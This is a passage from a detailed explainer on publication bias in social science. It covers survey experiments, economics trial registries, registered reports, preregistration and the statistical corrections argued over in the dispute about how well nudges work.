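The publication gap fell from 41 points to 30, and the share of null results that nobody wrote up fell by more than half. Moniz and colleagues suggest that the open science movement and the attention Franco's paper received persuaded more researchers to write up null results. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, states in its abstract, without giving figures, that researchers still leave insignificant results unwritten, but substantially less often than in the previous decade.

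The 11-point fall in the publication gap could be due to chance, because with so few experiments its standard error is about 12 points. The drop in unwritten null results is too large to be chance, but the two teams defined null results differently. Franco and colleagues had a mixed category, which held 82 experiments. Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the result for the main hypothesis was significant, and 43% of the funded researchers said no, whereas only 22% of the earlier results were null. The later survey probably counted as null many experiments that Franco and colleagues would have called mixed. Researchers had written up 88% of the mixed experiments in the earlier study, so counting such experiments as null would lower the share of null results left unwritten.

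As a rough estimate of the size of this problem, moving enough typical mixed experiments into the earlier null group to bring it up to 43% would lower the share of null results never written up from 65% to about 39%, much closer to the later 28%. The earlier publication gap would shrink to about 23 points, smaller than the later one. Researchers may well have become more willing to write up null results, but these two studies do not establish that the publication gap has narrowed.

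The newer survey gives better evidence about journals' decisions because it asked separately about submission. Among funded researchers who submitted a paper, 21 of 26 with non-significant results were published (81%), as were 46 of 56 with significant ones (82%). The difference is not significant, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of about 18 points either way. Moniz and colleagues also surveyed researchers whom TESS had turned down but who ran their experiments anyway, mostly on cheap online samples. In that group, journals published 80% of the non-significant submissions and 72% of the significant ones. With the two groups pooled, the rates are 80% for non-significant results and 75% for significant ones, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from a 6-point disadvantage for null results to a 16-point advantage. This rules out a large penalty against null results among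 the papers that journals received.

The study does not show how journals would have treated the papers they never received. Funded researchers submitted 26 of their 46 non-significant results but 56 of their 61 significant ones. If they held back the weaker null papers, journals received an unusually good selection, and equal acceptance rates could conceal some bias. Moniz and colleagues accept this possibility but think many authors simply misjudge their chances. Non-response is less of a concern. Nearly a third of the applicants did not answer, but the team took a small random sample of their TESS experiments, analysed the data, looked for publications and found the same pattern.

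### Missing hypotheses in economics

*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) counted hypotheses instead of studies, because published papers can also leave out some of a trial's results. It coded 5,057 preregistered hypotheses from 317 randomised trials registered in the American Economic Association's registry between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years after registration, only 42% of the hypotheses had publicly available results, and 64% of those results were null.

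The team defined "available" generously. Under the analysis plan, *Pre-registration, Reporting Guidelines and Publication Patterns in Economics* (2024), a result counted if a numerical estimate existed anywhere in the public record, however hard it was to find, and even if the authors had modified the hypothesis somewhat. According to the slides for *Beyond Publication Bias*, the share counted as available falls from 42% to 24% if the result must appear in the main text and match the registered hypothesis exactly.

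Most of the missing results belong to trials that produced a paper. The slides show that 256 of the 317 trials had one, and that those papers covered an average of 52% of the registered hypotheses. The 61 trials without a paper account for only about a third of the missing results. A study that followed whole trials, as Franco's did, would have recorded those 256 as written up and missed the results their papers left out.

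Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found little evidence that null results were disproportionately missing. This does not contradict the TESS studies, which measured something different. A paper can report ten null results and still be published because an eleventh was significant. The slides contain slight evidence of such selection at the most competitive journals. In the 31 trials published in one of the top five economics journals, 51% of the available results were null, compared with 66% in other journals.

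The share of null results could also be high among the available results and even higher among the missing ones. If 80% of the missing results were null, economists would have reported about 37% of all their null results and 56% of their significant ones. That would be a substantial bias, yet 64% of the available results would still be null. To find out whether null results go missing more often, the team had to ask the authors what the missing results were.

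### Writing to the authors

The team ran its request for results as a randomised trial. A control group of 51 studies received no request. Researchers on 90 studies received an email about the importance of reporting all results, with a blank form. For another 88, the team sent a form already filled in with each registered hypothesis and the closest result it had found, and asked the researchers to correct it and fill the gaps. The team also offered researchers on the last 88 studies 30 hours of a research assistant's time, or $1,500 to hire one.

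The blank form had almost no effect, while the completed form raised the share of available hypotheses by about 6 percentage points. According to the slides, the completed form drew an informative reply for 60% of the studies that received it, twice the rate for the blank form. The offer of help had no further effect. Fourteen teams expressed interest, six used an assistant from Berkeley, and none took the money. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues report that direct contact reduced the share of hypotheses with neither results nor an explanation by 16.4 percentage points.

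Authors gave reasons for 653 missing hypotheses, from 48 studies:

| Reason | Share of explained hypotheses |
|---|---|
| The programme failed or never ran | 18% |
| The programme ran, but nobody collected the data | 31% |
| The data were bad | 6% |
| The analysis was still to be done | 20% |
| The data gave too little statistical power | 19% |
| The authors and the team disagreed about the hypothesis | 5% |

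About half of these hypotheses were never tested, so there was no result to hide. The true file drawer must therefore be smaller than the missing 58%, all of which the team counts as part of it. (The team had already dropped trials it knew had been cancelled.) The answer about low power is harder to interpret. Some of those authors may have decided not to run a test that was unlikely to detect an effect, and others may have run it, found nothing and blamed the sample.

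The recovered results were 68% null, close to the 64% among results already available, and the team treats this as a sign that the composition is the same. But this is weak evidence about the results still missing. The 221 recovered hypotheses came from only 27 studies. More than half had been public all along, but the team had overlooked them. Another fifth were also public, but the team had at first judged them inconsistent with the registered hypothesis. Only a quarter, about 55 hypotheses from 11 studies, had been unavailable before. An earlier abstract of the paper reports new estimates for 10% of the missing hypotheses, but based on the slides' figures, the share that had really been unavailable is closer to 4%. These also came from authors who still had the results and were willing to send them, and authors with awkward results could choose not to reply.

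Deciding what counted as a registered hypothesis also took judgement. When authors checked the team's wording of 620 hypotheses, they agreed with 82%. Registered trials are also a select group. *Research Registries*, an earlier assessment of the same registry, found that more than 90% of randomised trials in economics were not registered, and that only half of those registered were entered before the programme began. Economists who registered early in 2015 were probably more careful about reporting than most of their colleagues, in which case the 42% figure makes reporting in the field look better than it is.

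### Estimating results that nobody has seen

The registry entry for an abandoned trial gives the plan and often the intended sample size, but no result. In *Characterizing the File Drawer*, Bergman and Chowanajin (2026) tried to learn more from those two pieces of information. They collected randomised trials of cheap programmes that use text messages, phone calls or apps to involve parents in their children's schooling. They searched registries, funders' databases and research archives, wrote to researchers, and found 58 trials with a written report and 24 without one.

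They knew the planned sample size for 21 of the 24. Among the written-up trials, sample size predicts the standard error, so they could estimate how precise each missing trial would have been. They also used the written-up trials to estimate how much the true effect varies between programmes. Together these estimates give the probability that a trial of a given size reaches significance. They then used a model to find the pair of write-up rates, one for significant results and one for the others, that best fits both the results of the written-up trials and the number and size of the missing ones.

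For test scores, which had the most data, the estimated write-up rate was 87% for significant results and 75% for the rest. This 12-point gap is far smaller than the 60-point gap in Franco's data. The gaps were wider for grades (99% against 72%), attendance (99% against 74%) and enrolment (99% against 60%). The model estimated that the average effect was 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations lower in trials that were not written up than in those that were. That difference is not trivial, since the corrected average effect on test scores is only 0.05, but the estimates do not suggest that many trials of harmful programmes went unreported. Readers of the published trials would be right that the programmes have a benefit on average, but would overestimate its size.

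All of this is inferred, because the model includes no results from the missing trials. It also assumes that null results are never written up more often than significant ones, so it could not have shown a bias in favour of null results. It caps every write-up rate at 99.5%, and the three estimates of 99% are close to that limit, which usually means that the data are too sparse to determine the rate. Bergman and Chowanajin warn that the estimates for the smaller groups, especially enrolment, are weakly identified. Their estimates of average effects on test scores changed little when they assumed that more trials were missing.

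Their definition of an unwritten trial raises the same difficulty as the economics registry. It requires only evidence that somebody planned a trial, so some of the 24 may never have taken place. Others may still be written up, since the search ended in December 2025. Trials with no registration, grant record or colleague to report them could not be counted.

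## Registered reports compared with ordinary papers

Journals can avoid some publication bias by deciding whether to publish a study before anyone knows its result. A paper accepted this way is called a registered report. Because the result can't affect the decision, registered reports give some idea of how often hypotheses would be supported in a literature without publication bias.

### Two rounds of review

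At Stage 1, before collecting any data, the authors submit an introduction, methods and an analysis plan. Reviewers consider whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it, and they can ask for a larger sample while there is still time to recruit one. If they are satisfied, the editor grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the finished paper whatever the results, provided the authors carry out the plan.

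At Stage 2 the authors submit the complete paper. According to *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science*, reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and reported any departures from it, and disregard the results. *Practical routes to preregistration* adds that authors may make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's approval, but can add exploratory analyses. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

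In-principle acceptance stops editors and reviewers from selecting papers for their significant results. It also removes much of the reason for authors to leave null results unwritten, as happened to most of those in the survey experiments Franco studied. The Stage 2 check makes it hard to p-hack or drop an outcome without anyone noticing. But authors can still withdraw a study after seeing a disappointing result, and a loosely worded hypothesis leaves them room to claim support for it. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O’Mahony (2023) found that hypotheses were no easier to identify in registered reports than in ordinary papers.

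### Positive results in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared registered reports with ordinary papers in psychology. *Positive result rates in psychology*, an earlier conference abstract from the same project, describes the method. For the ordinary papers, the team searched psychology and psychiatry journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis" and drew a random sample from 2013 to 2018. For the registered reports, they started with a list kept by the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, and removed papers that were outside psychology or not clearly registered reports. They then recorded whether the results supported the first hypothesis in each paper, counting partial support as support.

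The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the 152 ordinary papers and 44% of the 71 registered reports. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, and replications might fail more often than new work. O'Mahony notes that without the replications, the figure for registered reports rises to 50%, while the figure for ordinary papers hardly changes. The replications in registered reports therefore succeeded less often than the new studies, but they account for only about 6 points of the 52-point gap.

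As in the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, both true and false hypotheses produce positive results, so the expected rate is:

share positive = (share true × power) + (share false × error rate)

If every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, the share of positive results would equal the power of their studies. A rate of 96% would then require 96% power, well above the usual target of 80%. If some hypotheses were false, the required power would be even higher. Even with perfect power and a 5% false positive rate, about 96% of the hypotheses would have to be true.

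Because partial support counts as support, ordinary papers could reach the observed rate without exceptional power. If researchers test a true hypothesis on two independent measures, each with 80% power, the chance that at least one supports it is 96%. However, nearly all the hypotheses in ordinary papers would still have to be true.

The rate for registered reports is much easier to believe. Reviewers of registered reports often insist on large samples, so 90% power is a reasonable assumption. The share of true hypotheses is then (0.44 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 46%. At 80% power the share would be 52%, and at 50% it would be 87%. With only 71 papers, the sampling error is also considerable. The 95% interval around the 44% runs from about 33% to 55%, which at 90% power implies that between 33% and 59% of the hypotheses were true.

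Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, had already found a similar rate. Of the 296 clearly stated hypotheses in 113 registered reports from psychology and biomedicine, 60.5% were unsupported (66.0% for replications and 54.5% for original research). This is only partly independent confirmation. The two samples must overlap heavily, because Allen and Mehler used the Center for Open Science's list two months before Scheel's cutoff date. They also had no sample of ordinary papers and relied on published estimates that 5% to 20% of results in the wider literature are null.

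### How much the file drawer could explain

Allen and Mehler suggest that the difference in null results between registered reports and other papers can be used to estimate the file drawer of unpublished null results. Suppose this file drawer explains the whole difference, and ordinary studies support their hypotheses 44% of the time, as registered reports do. For 96% of published ordinary papers to report support, researchers and journals would have to be about 30 times as likely to publish a positive result as a null one.

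In Franco's experiments, positive results were only about three times as likely to be published as null results. Selection of that strength would raise the share of positive papers from 44% to about 70%. To reach 96%, about 89% of the studies would have had to look positive before anyone decided what to publish. P-hacking could supply some of those extra positive results, and so could rewriting a hypothesis to fit the data, known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known). Researchers may also test safer hypotheses in ordinary papers.

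### Riskier hypotheses, different authors and better methods

Scheel's design can directly remove only one of these rival explanations, replications. Researchers might also choose the registered format for ideas they doubt, because in-principle acceptance protects them if the idea fails. By the arithmetic above, this could explain the whole gap only if ordinary papers tested almost exclusively true hypotheses, but it could easily explain part of it.

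O'Mahony compared the two more closely, matching each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, with as similar a topic and design as possible. Only three journals in Scheel's data had supplied both kinds of paper, so stricter editorial policies could have influenced that result. O'Mahony also counted every hypothesis, because researchers may put their successes first in ordinary papers. After excluding papers with no hypothesis, she had 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary papers. On average, the results at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper.

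O'Mahony considers this result very similar to Scheel's, and the medians (50% and 100%) do look similar to Scheel's figures. But the gap between the averages is 32 points instead of 52, and a 78% success rate is possible, while 96% is nearly impossible. At 90% power, a literature would reach 78% if about 86% of its hypotheses were true. Safer hypotheses could therefore, in theory, explain O'Mahony's entire gap. The coders in both studies also knew which papers were registered reports, which could have affected how they judged unclear cases.

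Parapsychology offers an unusual way to test the idea that hypotheses in registered reports are riskier. If psychic abilities do not exist, every hypothesis that they do is false, and no researcher can pick a safer one. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version of the registered format from 1976 to 1993, inviting researchers to submit their designs before collecting data. In *Registered reports*, Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019) compared 25 of these papers with 35 ordinary ones from the same journal. An assistant removed the page that revealed each paper's format before two of the three researchers coded the results.

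Only 8.4% of the 131 hypotheses in the registered papers were significant, compared with 28.4% of the 232 in the ordinary papers. If none of the hypotheses were true, the formula would predict 5%, which is within the interval for the registered papers (4.0% to 16.8%) and far below the rate for the ordinary ones. For anyone who doubts that psychic powers exist, this is good evidence that risky hypotheses are not needed to produce a large gap. It does not show whether the registered studies had more careful authors or better safeguards. The editors did not keep the original plans, so nobody can check how closely the authors followed them.

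Better methods could change the rate of positive results in either direction. Larger samples give more power, which should produce more positive results when hypotheses are true, so they cannot explain why registered reports have fewer. Tighter controls would reduce spurious effects, which could lower the rate. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports much higher for rigour than 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, and about the same for novelty and creativity. Registered reports may well have better controls, then, but these may result from Stage 1 review, which would make them a benefit of the format.

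Differences between authors are harder to rule out, because researchers choose for themselves whether to use the format. A compulsory rule avoids that problem. Wiseman and colleagues cite a study of trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, before and after US authorities began requiring researchers to register their plans in 2000. The share reporting a significant benefit or other effect fell from 57% to 8%. Careful researchers could not have selected themselves into the later group, although treatments and trial methods may also have changed over the years. The rule required registration but did not promise publication, so the study is evidence about fixing plans in advance, not about registered reports themselves.

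Even if all these differences could be ruled out, the comparison would not show how much of the gap comes from p-hacking and how much from the file drawer, since registered reports restrict both. Papers that are only preregistered should help separate the two, because a public plan limits p-hacking but the decision to publish still comes after the results are known.

### Why preregistration alone makes less difference

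Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, compared the main effects in 93 preregistered psychology papers with those in 900 others. Only 16 of the 93 described themselves as registered reports. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe a later comparison that left out registered reports and matched each preregistered psychology study to a related one that was not preregistered. They also made their own comparison in parapsychology, using a registry whose administrators review each plan.

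Two other comparisons cover different fields. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,006 sports science articles from 2024, of which 201 were preregistered. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* (Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker, 2026) examined 515 studies linking psychological traits or symptoms to brain measurements, of which only 26 were preregistered.

| Comparison | What counts as positive | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
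|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and Schwarz, psychology | Main effect significant | 64% | 79% |
| Matched psychology studies, described by Wiseman and Watt | Any formal result that is positive | About 68% | About 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues, sports science | Hypothesis fully supported | 46% | 57% |
| Wacker and colleagues, brain studies | At least one significant association | 81% | 97% |
| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology | Hypothesis supported | 16% | 47% |

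The studies define a positive result differently, so it is unwise to compare rates between rows. Counting partial support as positive, as Scheel did, would raise the sports science figures to 72% and 85%. The matched psychology comparison counted every formal analysis in a paper, including many that mattered little to its main claim. Authors have less reason to p-hack those analyses, so including them may have hidden a difference in the results that did matter.

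In Schäfer and Schwarz's data, a modest gap in positive results also concealed a large gap in effect sizes. The median correlation was 0.16 in the preregistered papers and 0.36 in the others. But the preregistered studies could reach significance with much weaker effects because they were larger, with a median of 268 participants instead of 89. A correlation of about 0.12 is significant with 268 people, while 89 people would need about 0.21. Some of the difference in effect sizes may have nothing to do with bias, since more than half of the preregistered papers were replications and the ordinary ones went back as far as 1912.

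Preregistration also doesn't stop researchers from leaving null results unpublished. If they publish as selectively as they did in Franco's experiments, the published record can still contain far too many positive results, even when researchers plan their studies honestly and follow those plans exactly.

Authors often do not follow their preregistered plans. Of the 134 preregistered sports science papers that stated a hypothesis, 80 had registered no hypothesis and another 13 had registered a different one. Bennett and colleagues could not tell whether those authors had invented a hypothesis after seeing the data or added one for another reason, such as thinking the journal wanted it. They also found 12 papers that had left out a registered hypothesis, and the results went against the hypothesis in 7 of them.

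The brain studies show how much this freedom can matter. Of the 26 preregistered studies, 21 reported a significant association of some kind, but only 12 (46%) reported one that they had registered in advance and in the predicted direction. The positive results in the other nine were all unregistered. Differences between authors or fields can't explain this contrast, because both counts come from the same studies. Fifteen of the 26 teams had already collected at least some of their data when they registered their plans, so the plans were not always made blind.

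Wiseman and Watt argue that registries reduce biased reporting only when someone examines the plans closely. The parapsychology registry's administrators ask for revisions to almost every plan, then post it publicly and permanently. Most psychology registries have no such review. The large difference in parapsychology fits their argument, but it comes from one small field, and 15 of the 53 eligible studies had not posted results. The 16% success rate is well above the 5% expected if psychic abilities do not exist. Some null results may still be missing, and registering a plan cannot prevent a faulty experiment that lets participants pick up the right answer by ordinary means.

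## Signs of missing results in the published record

In most fields nobody keeps a list of every study that started, and registered reports are rare, so researchers who suspect publication bias have only the published papers to work with. They can count the positive results and ask whether so many are believable, or look for patterns that selective publication would produce in the reported results. Some methods also estimate what the average result would have been if every study had been published.

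### Counting positive papers

Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, searched journals in every discipline for papers using variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis" and recorded whether each paper supported the first hypothesis it stated. Of the 2,434 papers, 84% reported full or partial support, ranging from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. Scheel later did the same kind of search in psychology.

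Statistical power can't explain that order, because it is usually lower in psychology than in the physical sciences, which should have given psychologists fewer positive results than astronomers. Fanelli concluded that researchers in the "softer" fields either test hypotheses that are more likely to be true or have more freedom in how they analyse and report their data. The counts are consistent with either explanation. Wording may also contribute, if astronomers tend to write that they tested a hypothesis mainly when they have ruled one out. Fanelli also knew each paper's field while classifying its result, which may have influenced the classification.

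Fanelli's *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2012) examined more than 4,600 papers published between 1990 and 2007. According to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, the share reporting positive results rose from 70% to 86% over that period because the number of positive papers grew faster, while the absolute number of negative papers did not fall.

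*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) reports a much larger count, from political science. It used a large language model to code 101,475 articles from 156 journals. In an earlier test, the model had found more of the relevant details than trained graduate students did. Among the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% of abstracts reported a significant result and 18% reported a null one. Only 1.7% reported only null results, and 0.42% claimed to rule out a meaningful effect, for instance with an equivalence test. The share reporting only null results has barely changed since 2010. It is 6.3% among preregistered studies and 13% in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, the highest of any journal.

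### What a 2% share of null papers implies

Suppose each study runs one test and 60% of the tests come out null. If 2% of published papers are null, a significant result is 73.5 times as likely to be published as a null one ((98/40) / (2/60)).

However, few political science papers rest on a single test. With five independent tests, each with a 60% chance of being null, only 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, of studies would find no significant results. The ratio then falls to (98/92.2) / (2/7.8), or about 4. The table shows, under other assumptions, how many times more likely a study with at least one significant result is to be published than a study with none.

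| Independent tests per study | 60% of tests null | 80% of tests null |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 196 |
| 5 | 4 | 24 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 6 |

If each study included ten independent tests and 60% of tests gave null results, fewer than 1% of studies would have only null results. Such studies could therefore make up 2% of published studies without any selection against them.

Briggs and colleagues do allow for several tests per study, and set the number at five. They assume that three quarters of the hypotheses are true and that power averages 25%, an estimate from earlier work on political science. Together these assumptions make 80% of test results null, and a study with no significant result then has about a 3.8% chance of being published with a null result in its abstract. They treat any study with a significant result as certain to be published, which makes it about 26 times as likely to appear.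 Power would have to be about 52% to lower the share of null results to 60%, and they consider even 50% implausibly high.

They also vary the assumptions, and report that the chance of publishing a null-only abstract stays below 10% even with many tests and fewer nulls. But their model estimates this probability for each null result, not for the study. If a study has ten null results, each with a 9% chance of being reported, the study has about a 60% chance of appearing. Their case for strong selection therefore depends on low power and a modest number of separate tests. They point out that tests within a paper are often correlated, which lowers the effective number, and perfectly correlated tests would count as one. A ratio above ten seems likely for political science, though a hundred is hard to defend for whole studies.

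The number of tests also explains part of the conflict with the economics registry, where 64% of the available results were null. The registered trials had about 16 hypotheses each, and their papers covered roughly half. If each paper reports eight independent results, and each result has a 64% chance of being null, only about 3% of papers will report only null results. Correlated hypotheses would raise that figure, but the two findings still conflict much less than they appear to.

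The rest of the disagreement comes mostly from what the two teams counted. The economists counted results from anywhere in the public record, while Briggs and colleagues read only abstracts, 78% of which mention only significant results. If each study ran five tests and 60% of tests gave null results, just 1% of studies would have five significant results. Authors must therefore be leaving most of their null results out of the abstract, though they may still report them in the paper.

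### Test statistics just past the threshold

Selection should also be visible near the threshold for significance, a z of 1.96, where z is the test statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. Without selection, a z of 1.97 should be about as common as one of 1.95. If a literature contains many more results just above the threshold than just below it, people must have altered analyses to reach the threshold or left results below it unpublished.

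Selective publication and p-hacking can both produce an excess of results just above the significance cutoff. Consider a case with 100 results just below the cutoff and 100 just above it. If researchers and journals drop two thirds of the lower group, about 33 remain against 100. If researchers publish every result but p-hack half of the lower group over the cutoff, 50 remain against 150. The ratio is about 3 to 1 either way. R-bloggers (2013) describes a simulation of 10,000 studies by honest researchers, in which most effects are zero and journals demand significance. It reproduced a pattern near the cutoff that Gerber and Malhotra had interpreted as a sign of opportunistic analysis in political science.

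Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, in *Methods matter*, found more signs of p-hacking in economics papers that used instrumental variables, a way of estimating cause and effect from non-experimental data, than in those that used randomised trials. This difference suggests p-hacking rather than journals' bias against null results, because instrumental variables leave more choices to the analyst, while journals would presumably dislike null results whatever the method.

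Rounding can create false bunching just above the significance threshold. A paper that reports an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01 appears to have a z of exactly 2, although the unrounded ratio could be anything from 1 to 5. Critics adjusted the economics data for rounding, and Brodeur and colleagues say that all their findings held up except the weakest one.

### Funnel plots, Egger's test and trim-and-fill

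A meta-analyst can also use a funnel plot to compare small studies with large ones. The plot shows each study as a point, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, arranged so that the most precise studies are at the top. If all the studies estimate the same effect and none are missing, the precise ones cluster together and the less precise ones spread evenly to both sides below them, forming an upside-down funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the funnel's lower corners is empty.

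Egger's test measures this lopsidedness by fitting a line that predicts a study's effect from its standard error. A slope near zero means that small and large studies find similar effects on average. If the true effect is zero and only significant positive results appear, the formula for the average significant estimate gives 2.34 standard errors, so the slope should be about 2.34. The line's value at a standard error of zero predicts what a perfectly precise study would find, and so serves as a corrected estimate of the effect.

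Trim-and-fill is another way to correct the average. The analyst removes the most extreme studies from the crowded side of the funnel until the rest look symmetrical, and takes the average of the rest as the centre. The analyst then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each, which lowers the average. If the centre is 0.2, for example, the mirror image of a small study that found 0.7 is a study that found −0.3. The method assumes that the missing studies are those with the lowest results, but selection on significance mostly removes results around zero.

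### The fail-safe number

Rosenthal's fail-safe number, from the paper that named the file drawer problem, leaves the average alone. It is the number of hidden studies, averaging no effect at all, that would make a significant body of evidence non-significant. One simple way to combine k studies is to add up their z-values and divide by √k. Adding N hidden studies whose z-values average zero leaves the sum unchanged but increases the divisor to √(k + N). The combined result stops being significant, on a one-sided test at the 5% level, when it falls to 1.645. Solving for N gives:

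N = (sum of z)² / 2.706 − k

For ten studies with a z of 2 each, the sum is 20, so N is 400 / 2.706 − 10, or about 138. A reader might doubt that there are 138 unpublished studies for every ten published ones, and conclude that missing studies don't threaten the effect.

That conclusion depends on the hidden studies averaging zero. If the treatment is useless and only significant positive results appear, the hidden studies lack the highest z-values, so they average about −0.06. This reduces the number of hidden studies needed from 138 to about 77. If all the hidden studies point in the wrong direction, with z-values averaging −0.8, fifteen are enough. And if only one useless study in forty reaches a significant positive result, we should expect about 390 hidden studies for every ten published, so even a threshold of 138 offers little protection.

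The ten results also suggest selection. A study whose expected z is 2 has only about a 52% chance of passing 1.96, so all ten studies would pass in only about one of every 750 such sets. Yet the fail-safe formula gives a reassuringly high number for these results.

### Selection models

Instead of guessing what the hidden studies found, a selection model treats the publication rule as something to estimate. The statistician Larry Hedges set out an influential version in 1992, and the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy developed the approach further in 2019. For a study with standard error s, the probability density of a published estimate x is:

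published density = w(x/s) × f(x) / A

Here f(x) is the ordinary normal curve for the estimate, which depends on the average true effect and on how much true effects vary between studies. The weight w is the relative chance of publication for a result with that z-value, often 1 for significant results and a lower number for the rest. A is the average weight over all the estimates the study could have produced, and dividing by it makes the total probability equal 1. Multiplying the densities of all the published studies gives the weighted likelihood. A computer then searches for the average effect, spread and weights that maximize this likelihood.

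With a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the small drug trial had a 17% chance of a significant positive result. If other results are a fifth as likely to be published, A is 0.17 + 0.2 × 0.83, or about 0.34, and significant positive results make up about half of the published trials instead of a sixth. An analyst who knew the weight of 0.2 could work backwards from that share to the true effect.

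A sudden drop in the number of test statistics below 1.96 suggests selective publication at that threshold. A shortage of small effects among small studies also suggests selection, provided that true effects are unrelated to standard errors. These patterns can be used to estimate only relative chances of publication, because halving every study's chance would leave them unchanged. Replication Index's *Mindful Meta-Analysis* (2025) recommends selection models that allow true effects to vary, because most other corrections estimate a single effect and leave out the variation.

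### The dispute over nudging

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, such as a default option or a reminder, that leaves people free to choose otherwise. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined about 450 effects from more than 200 studies and reported an average of 0.45 standard deviations, which a correction to the data reduced to 0.43. The funnel plot was lopsided, with an Egger slope of 2.28 before the correction and 2.10 after it. They also calculated the average under two assumed strengths of publication bias, but kept the average without this adjustment as their main result because the funnel plot only partly supported the stronger assumption.

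Three critical letters followed in July 2022. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three corrections. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) used robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which fits both selection models and Egger-type regressions and gives the most weight to those that best predict the data.

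| Method | Average effect of a nudge | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.43 | Mertens and colleagues |
| Assumed moderate selection | 0.31 | Mertens and colleagues |
| Assumed severe selection | 0.08 | Mertens and colleagues |
| Trim-and-fill | 0.08 | Szaszi and colleagues |
| Adequately powered studies only | 0.07 | Szaszi and colleagues |
| Andrews–Kasy selection model | −0.01 | Szaszi and colleagues |
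| RoBMA, all estimates | 0.04 | Maier and colleagues |
| RoBMA, most precise estimate per study | 0.11 | Maier and colleagues |

The title of the letter by Maier and colleagues is easy to misread, because "no evidence" meant that the question was undecided. Across all the estimates, the data were almost equally probable with and without an average effect. With only the most precise estimates, the data favoured an effect by about 3 to 1. For nudges that merely provide information, they favoured no average effect by 34 to 1. In a *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier's team wrote that with hindsight they would have put "overall" in the title, and estimated that 21.5% of the nudges had effects above 0.3.

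Szaszi's team cared less about the average effect of nudges than about how widely the effects vary, and argued that nobody has identified when nudges work. Andrew Gelman, a member of the team, later stressed in Statistical Modeling's *joe simmons leif nelson and uri simonsohn agree with us* (2023) that they had not proposed an average. In *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) still judged that researchers could not reliably predict when nudges work.

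Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, argued that neither average effect, 0.43 or zero, is meaningful. The largest food effect in the data, 3.08, came from a cafeteria study in which people ate more pasta when served bigger portions. The smallest, −0.24, came from a study of a menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately. The average of the two, 1.42, would not help anyone design a menu. Barbara Rolls, who ran the cafeteria study, replied that it had not involved a nudge.

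They also found selection among the results of a published trial, which a search for missing studies could not have fixed. The trial tested bedtime reminders for 46 teenagers and reported no overall effect on sleep, but the meta-analysis included only the significant result for 20 non-Hispanic white participants, an effect of 1.18. Mertens's team had asked for the other participants' results and received no answer. Maier's team would use the corrected average for similar nudges to shrink that estimate to 0.07. This is sensible if the nudges are comparable.

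Another reason Simmons and colleagues distrusted the corrections was that RoBMA estimated an average effect of zero for financial nudges, with no clear sign of variation. That would mean that neither a default insurance policy nor a reminder about an honour code has any effect. Defaults have large effects in many settings, so this result suggests that the correction went too far, at least for financial nudges.

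The most recent objection is to the reanalyses' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical normal curve. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive, whereas both reanalyses imply that nearly half of all true effects are negative. A symmetrical curve centred near zero must have a negative half, and since few negative results are in print, the models imply that most of them went unpublished. But nudges may rarely backfire. Most could have small positive effects and a few could have large ones, in which case the published estimates would also be lopsided, but the average true effect would be much higher.

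Replication Index fits a different model to the positive results alone and estimates an average true effect of 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. It finds no clear sign of selection at 1.96, but the interval is too wide to rule out substantial selection. The average covers only positive results, and a policymaker planning a new nudge does not know in advance whether it will be one of the successes.

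Noise should also produce negative estimates even if nudges seldom backfire. If a nudge has a true effect of 0.05 and the study's standard error is 0.15, the estimate will be negative 37% of the time. So if most nudges have effects near zero, many small studies should have reported negative estimates. In the third letter, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, Bakdash and Marusich (2022) found instead that the effects stop abruptly at or just below zero in four of six domains. That looks like missing results, although some of it could come from how researchers assign signs. For example, the team behind the vegetarian menu had expected it to reduce demand, so a coder could have recorded its effect as positive.

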